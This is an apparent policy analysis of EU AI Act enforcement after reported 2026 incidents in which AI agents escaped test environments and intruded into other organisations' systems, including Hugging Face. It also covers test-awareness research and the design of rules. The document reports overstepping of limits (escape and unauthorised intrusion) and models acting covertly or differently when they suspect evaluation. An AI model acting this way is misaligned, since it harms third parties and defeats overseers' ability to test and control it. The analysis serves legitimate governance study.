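The first real cases arose from incidents in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three instances of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

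Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who confirmed this on 31 July. The Commission gained the power to fine them two days later, so the companies cooperated before they could be fined for keeping quiet, although they knew the power was coming.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's commentary gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* mentions a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which is probably the source of the later date.

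Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received requests about safety, and about 20 others had received requests about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission has not published a full list of recipients.

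The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor a model after its release. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's commentary. These companies were easy to select because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary. The safety questions will take much longer to resolve because the AI Office has to judge whether the answers describe good practice.

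A reporting dispute followed in September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's agents had reportedly used the site to communicate before they broke into Hugging Face (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on whether the incident was "serious". The Act doesn't say exactly how bad an incident has to be to count as serious, so the Code's precise deadlines did not settle the dispute.

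On 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as the first test of the Act and reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) repeated the report without independently verifying it.

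On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about the incidents. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously weakens any reporting duty, because the Code's deadlines start only when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

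The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the companies had to describe every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. The panel met again on 23 November to plan its work, but the Commission announced no further action against either company.

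So far the Commission has only requested information, although some press reports call this an investigation. It has not accused either company of a breach. Virkkunen told ECO that such requests always come first and that investigations could follow. The Temu case took 19 months from formal proceedings to a fine. An AI case that opened in January 2027 and moved at the same speed would end in August 2028, while Trump was still president.

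### The AI Office's capacity

Two staffing figures circulated in July 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, while the Commission official who spoke to Soares counted 38 working on AI safety. These are probably nearly the same people, counted on different dates or under a slightly different definition.

The unit has 36 people to question about ten companies on safety, or fewer than four per company. They must read long technical reports, check the companies' answers against other evidence and prepare decisions that can withstand a court challenge. The unit can use the scientific panel and hire outside experts, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee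 who reveals that a company left a bad test result out of its report could save the unit months of work.

According to etailment, the Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. This could reduce its reliance on companies' own test results, as outside product tests did in the Temu case. But the Commission would still need companies to provide the models, so the environments would be of little use if a developer refused access.

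### How far the Commission can reach

The authorised representative of a developer outside the EU keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and inform the AI Office. The representative, which may be a small firm with many clients, gives officials a contact, but it can't retrain a model or produce test results that the developer won't send.

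A regulator can force a developer to pay a fine only if the developer has assets within the regulator's legal reach. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce a fine through member states' courts, which can seize bank accounts or money owed by European customers. American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. A company with offices, data centres and thousands of business customers in Europe would therefore find it hard to avoid paying. One that sold a few subscriptions from California could ignore the fine if it was willing to give up those sales.

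In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The authority could make the service harder to obtain in Italy, but it had little power over what the companies did in China.

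The AI Act's own scope may be a greater obstacle in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Because the July incidents happened during tests, some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. A Commission official disagrees in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, arguing that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

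The official's reading makes practical sense, because an agent that attacks other companies' servers is no longer confined to a test. But it is a broad reading of the exclusion and might not cover an escape that did no damage in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, also argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but warns that the duty may not cover future ones. The exclusion would be harder for the company to rely on if the escaped model was already on sale. A company facing a fine over events in July could also argue that the Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August.

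### X's court case and the US application

X and Musk are each asking the General Court to annul the €120 million DSA fine. X filed its appeal on 16 February 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*. The United States has only asked to join, despite that headline. The court must first decide whether the US government has a sufficient interest in the result, and it appears not to have ruled on this by early December.

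The application could fail. EU member states can join any case, but others must normally show a direct interest in whether the disputed decision stands. Wanting the law to develop in a particular direction is not enough. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) says that the government wants the judgment to fit how territorial jurisdiction is "generally understood in international law". That sounds more like an interest in the law than in whether the fine stands. The department also cites the harm that the ruling could do to American digital companies, which is a more concrete but still indirect interest. If the court refuses the application, X can make the same arguments itself.

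On jurisdiction, the US government argues that the Commission reached companies outside its territory. A state can normally enforce its laws only against people and conduct with a sufficient connection to it. X has an Irish subsidiary and millions of European users, so the Commission can easily show that connection. Aliyeva reports in *US supports Musk’s challenge to EU fine on X* that the Commission has defended the fine by saying the breaches affected users in the EU. Henrys adds in *United States seeks to join Elon Musk's challenge* that the Commission's general position is that EU laws do not target any nationality.

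European precedent favours the Commission on this point. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), a competition case, the Court of Justice confirmed that EU law can apply to conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The DSA covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the provider is based, and the AI Act similarly covers developers that put models on the EU market.

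The argument about the corporate veil is harder for the Commission. The corporate veil is the legal separation between a company and its owners. Because of it, someone the company owes money can't normally demand payment from its shareholders or from other companies they own. The Commission made X's companies and Musk jointly liable, so it can collect the whole fine from any of them. It based the fine on the turnover of the "single economic unit" that Musk ultimately controls, or on the turnover of X Holdings Corp. The US government objects that this exposes Musk to liability as a private individual and involves American companies that have nothing to do with X.

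The idea of a single economic unit comes from EU competition law. If a parent company decides how its subsidiary behaves, the Commission can treat them as one business and fine the parent for the subsidiary's conduct. Without this rule, a large group could run a risky business through a subsidiary with hardly any money. X's case tests whether the same idea applies under the DSA and whether it extends to an individual and his other companies. The US government can reasonably object if a rocket company's sales can raise a social network's maximum fine. Its objection is weaker for X Holdings, which is much more closely connected to the service.

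The consequences for AI fines would depend on why the Commission lost. If the court found only that the Commission had treated X unfairly during the procedure, the Commission could correct the mistake and decide again.

A ruling that limited which companies' turnover counts towards the maximum fine would do more damage. The DSA caps fines at 6% of turnover, so a €120 million fine is lawful only if the relevant turnover is at least €2 billion. Article 101 of the AI Act refers to the turnover of the "provider" and does not specify whether this includes its parent and sister companies. A judgment on the DSA would not automatically decide that question, but developers would cite it.

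Suppose an AI laboratory with a turnover of €5 billion belongs to a group with a turnover of €200 billion. The maximum fine would be €6 billion if the court counted the whole group's turnover and €150 million if it counted only the laboratory's. If it counted only a European subsidiary with a turnover of €400 million, the maximum would be the Act's fixed alternative of €15 million. A ruling that counted only the laboratory would therefore matter most for AI developers in larger groups, such as Google's, and less for independent companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A ruling that counted only the European subsidiary would greatly reduce the maximum fines for independent companies too.

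A ruling that the Commission could not hold an American parent responsible would be even worse, because the parent usually trains the model and decides how to test it. The wording of both laws makes this unlikely. If the Commission lost only on group turnover, the legislature could amend the AI Act to mention it explicitly, but it would have to do so in public and probably under American pressure.

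### Whether to comply, sue or leave

A company can comply with a Commission decision while challenging it in court. Gulf News reports that X is doing both. An appeal to the General Court does not normally suspend the decision, so a company that waits for the judgment before changing anything may face further penalties if it loses. Legal costs are small compared with a large fine, the court may reduce the penalty, and the US government may offer its support. A developer with a large European business would therefore have good reason to make the changes it can tolerate and challenge the rest in court.

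Compliance is cheapest when the company would have done most of the work anyway. Better cyber tests might cost the developer in the earlier example a few million euros, and American state laws might require much of the same documentation. The developer would resist harder if the Commission demanded changes to the model itself, because it would have to pay to maintain a separate European version or risk losing customers by releasing a weaker version worldwide.

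The strength of a company's threat to leave depends on its European sales. The table keeps the developer's turnover at €40 billion and varies only the EU's share of it.

| EU share of turnover | Yearly EU revenue | Maximum fine | Fine compared with yearly EU revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €8 billion | €1.2 billion | About eight weeks |
| 3% | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | One year |
| 1% | €400 million | €1.2 billion | Three years |

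If the developer earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, it would lose far more by leaving than by paying even the largest possible fine once, and its customers would go to competitors. If Europe accounted for only 1% of turnover, leaving might be rational, especially since the profit it gave up would be smaller than the revenue. Leaving would not cancel a fine for an earlier breach, but the fine could be hard to collect if the company had no assets left in Europe.

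OpenAI's record suggests such exits tend to be short. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. It restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI now has much more European revenue to lose than it did then.

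A company can also stay in Europe and withhold only some of its products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next model that could handle both images and text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. A developer could similarly release a new model in the United States a year before offering it to Europeans. It would lose less business than by leaving entirely, and it would put pressure on the Commission because European companies would complain about having worse tools than their American competitors. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the EU must speed up work on its own models so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones. Until the EU has those models, threatening to withhold the best ones will give developers some leverage.

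Withdrawal from the EU would protect Europeans less from a dangerous AI model than from a harmful social network. If X left, most Europeans would stop seeing its posts. But criminals elsewhere could still use an AI model against a European hospital after its developer left, and an escaped agent could still attack a European server. The AI Office would also have lost most of its power to question the developer.

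## What precise AI rules cost in safety, and the designs in between

An AI law made up only of numbers, dates and fixed lists would spare the AI Office many disputes with developers, and critics would struggle to call it censorship. But nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is, so a precise rule has to rely on a proxy, such as the computation used in training or a test score. A developer can comply with the rule and still release a dangerous model.

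### What a computation threshold misses

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations counts only the computation used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the comparable American and British thresholds also exclude the computation used when people run the model. This matters because a model often does better when it can work for longer or try again.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the threshold, so the law does not presume that the model poses a systemic risk. Suppose also that the model breaks into a test network in 5% of its attempts. If it tries 50 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

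The extra attempts need very little computation. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so 50 attempts of a million tokens each need about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, around a millionth of the training computation. The repeated attempts turn an unreliable hacking tool into a fairly reliable one without changing the training computation that the law counts.

The example assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail all 50 times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that many techniques stop helping past a certain point, so an old model run with 100,000 times the computation might gain little from most of it.

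The benefit of extra running time depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this for the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely between models. A much larger increase added almost nothing on a medical test. On a set of hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a training threshold may be least informative about hacking, one of the dangers that most worry regulators.

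Developers can also give a small model much of a larger one's ability by training it on the larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists this possibility among the drawbacks of regulating by computation. The AI Act can cover such a model only if the Commission chooses to designate it.

### Why a fixed test score loses its meaning

A legislature could try to regulate capability directly, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that completes half the steps of a standard simulated cyberattack. The AI Security Institute's simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. McFadyen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stalled at a low level. A version of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 completed most of the steps on average and was the first model to finish both of the institute's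 simulated networks. Once several models can finish a test, it no longer shows which could do something much harder.

The score also depends on how long the tester lets the model work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, raising the token limit from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points on average. A developer facing this kind of rule would want a low score and could get one by setting a low limit. The law would therefore have to specify the limit too, and that limit might soon be too low to measure what newer models can do.

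A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts.

Later results are mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the study found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model asked to pour a liquid reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then poured it anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying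 Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on openly available models.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might misbehave in a test because it can tell that its actions have no consequences. Because the error can go either way, no standard adjustment can correct the scores. A regulator with some discretion could look at incident records or order a different test, but one bound by a fixed pass mark would have to accept the score.

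### Lists that leave out new risks

A fixed list of risks covers only what its drafters thought of. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, according to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026). If the legislators had finished two years earlier, the Act might have imposed no safety duties on frontier developers.

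Broader terms stay applicable for longer. "Loss of control" in the Code of Practice can cover agents that escape from a test and attack another company, even if its drafters didn't foresee this. But somebody has to decide whether a particular escape counts as loss of control.

### Seven designs between a bright line and an open duty

The table gives a judgement on each design. "Conjecture" marks answers that no case has tested.

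| Design | Makes precise | Leaves to judgement | Less exposed to the censorship charge? | Still catches a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact procedures around an open duty | Publication, deadlines, records | How much risk is acceptable | Slightly | Yes, if a regulator can reject the company's answer |
| Technical standards | How to test or protect a model | Which results are too dangerous | Probably (conjecture) | Better for known dangers (conjecture) |
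| Independent audits | Who checks, and how often | Whether the evidence is convincing | Probably (conjecture) | Sometimes, but a company can still deceive the auditor |
| Codes as proof of compliance | Steps a company can take | Whether they are enough for this model | Not if the code covers speech | Only if a regulator can look beyond the code |
| Updatable thresholds | Which developers the law covers | When to change the number | Hardly (conjecture) | More often than a fixed threshold (conjecture) |
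| Narrow list of catastrophic risks | Which harms count | How likely they are | Yes (conjecture) | Only for the listed harms |
| Independent enforcer | Who decides | Whatever the law leaves open | Slightly (conjecture) | More often, if it has enough staff (conjecture) |

### Exact procedures around an open duty

A law can require exact steps, as California's SB 53 does, but let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer can then take every step on time and still release a dangerous model, which makes the duties look like paperwork.

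The paperwork can still be useful as evidence, as Meta's own risk reports were in the case on scam advertisements. But the Commission could use those reports only because the DSA also let it judge whether Meta's measures were good enough. Precise procedures therefore improve safety most when a regulator can also enforce the open-ended duty behind them, as the AI Office can and California largely cannot.

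Precise rules offer limited protection from the censorship charge, as the US reaction to the fine over X's advertising archive showed. A deadline for reporting cyber incidents would probably be harder for critics to call censorship.

### Technical standards

A standard could specify how to run a test without setting a pass mark. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report results at a range of token limits, describe their methods, and compare models at the same limits. If the AI Office required this, a developer could no longer hide a dangerous ability by testing only at a small token limit. The office would still have to decide which results indicated too much danger.

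Standards take years to write, while AI changes within months. The EU delayed its rules on high-risk AI this year partly because the standards for them were not ready. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting developers of general-purpose models rely on the Code until a European standard exists. A standard for reporting results would also go out of date more slowly than one that named particular tests. Neither approach would help with a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

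A technical standard for cyber tests would be hard to present as censorship, but American companies could still call it a trade barrier, especially if European testers refused to accept equivalent American results.

### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts examine a developer's safety claims with access to confidential material. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so for now audits are more likely to catch carelessness than dishonesty.

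Auditing can also become box-ticking, especially when the company chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees company accountants. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

California has adopted a milder version. A law signed on 9 September requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising independent auditors, and procedures for suspending them, by January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Auditors may charge market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, so a company with something to hide can avoid an audit. Illinois closes that gap by making audits compulsory.

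The US government accepted external auditors in the White House accord, but it might still object to one who reports to the EU. An auditor who had to judge political persuasion would face the same accusation as the AI Office.

### Codes that count as proof of compliance

SB 813 changed a great deal in the legislature. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an earlier version gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, unless they had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. This would have made certification very attractive to companies, but it would also have made it harder for victims of a certified but dangerous model to win compensation.

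The final law treats an audit under a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A court can therefore give a careful company credit and still examine what its model did. But companies have less reason to take part when they get less certainty from it. A regulator that used the EU's Code in the same way would treat compliance as evidence and keep looking for dangers the Code had missed.

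Codes can make the censorship problem worse when they don't feel voluntary, as some Google employees found with the EU's code on disinformation. A code limited to security and weapons tests would be easier to defend, though officials could still informally pressure companies to sign it.

### Thresholds the regulator can update

Over time, a fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The AI Office would then spend more of its time on ordinary models while missing capable ones below the threshold.

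The AI Act already lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests combining two thresholds. One would cover every model above 10²⁶ operations. The other, which might be set at 10²⁴, would cover only models with further training that lets them benefit from more running time. The second threshold would cover the model in the hacking example if it had received that training, but it would also cover models from many smaller developers.

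Lobbyists can also press officials to change a numerical threshold. Washington could push for a higher one, and the Commission could raise it to release some developers from their strictest duties without repealing anything. Raising it to 10²⁶ might give only temporary relief, since Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unlike quietly dropping a case, changing the threshold would at least be public and apply to every company.

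Updating the number would hardly affect the censorship charge, because the threshold has nothing to do with speech.

### A narrow list of catastrophic risks

The EU could copy the American state laws and cover only catastrophic risks, such as mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. It would drop harmful manipulation and the Code's references to hateful or false content. Of the seven designs, this one would probably weaken the censorship charge most, because it would remove the passages a critic would quote. It would not address cost or sovereignty, the objections that US officials have actually made to the AI rules.

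Under rules limited to single disasters, the developer of a model that could deceive millions of voters would have no special duties unless the model could also kill people or cause enormous damage. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. These rules would miss those risks too, because the deaths would happen one at a time.

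Supporters of a narrow list can reply that other laws deal with such harms. The DSA, for example, now covers ChatGPT. But relying on it would move the argument about political speech back to the law Washington attacks most, and the DSA covers a model only if a very large European service is built on it.

New physical dangers are easier to cover. The legislature could add "any other capability that could kill more than 50 people in one incident" to the list. The AI Office would have to judge whether a capability met that test, but it would be judging a physical danger, not a political opinion.

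### An enforcer outside the Commission's political leadership

The last design keeps the same duties but changes who enforces them. The Commission negotiates trade with Washington while deciding cases against American companies. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a Google Search fine that competition officials had already prepared.

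Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, uses game theory to explain why an independent agency might help. Suppose that when a rule is enforced, the EU gains 10 and the US loses 5, and that if the US retaliates with a tariff, the EU loses 30 and the US loses another 8. If the Commission believes the US will impose the tariff, it will drop the case, because enforcing the rule would leave the EU with a net loss of 20. But if an agency has to enforce the rule regardless, the US loses 5 without a tariff and 13 with one, so it no longer makes sense for the US to impose it.

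This result depends on the tariff hurting the US. An administration that valued the revenue, or wanted to frighten other countries, might count the tariff as a gain. It could also press the EU to change the law itself, as the US pressed Canada over its digital tax. Bruegel acknowledges that a regulator's independence does not stop threats. In January 2026 the State Department threatened Britain after Ofcom, its independent regulator, opened an investigation into X. Bruegel considers such threats empty in the long run, but a single recent case can't establish that.

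The two proposals differ on AI. Bruegel would create an agency for the DSA alone, with 200 to 250 staff, and expects this to take three or four years. It would leave the AI Act with the Commission for now, because the rules are still changing and the people who draft them need the enforcers' expertise.

Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst, would turn an existing EU health and digital agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency that covers AI from the start. It would have 450 to 500 staff, with about 140 working on AI models and data, compared with 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit. They answer the point about timing by tying the change to the EU's 2028–2034 budget, by which time the AI rules should be more settled. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider by August 2029 whether a separate agency is necessary.

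EU law limits how much discretion such an agency could have. The Meroni doctrine once seemed to rule out most discretion, but in 2014 the Court of Justice allowed a financial regulator some, within clear criteria that courts could review. A duty to test for cyberattacks fits those limits better than a duty to protect civic discourse. More precise safety duties would therefore make an independent enforcer easier to defend in court, even if they did not persuade the US government.

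An agency with more staff and no trade negotiations to protect would probably pursue more cases, but it would still need the developer to hand over the model. Zenner and Koomen would also leave the Commission to decide which models count as posing systemic risk, so a government that wanted to shield a model below the threshold could still lobby politicians.
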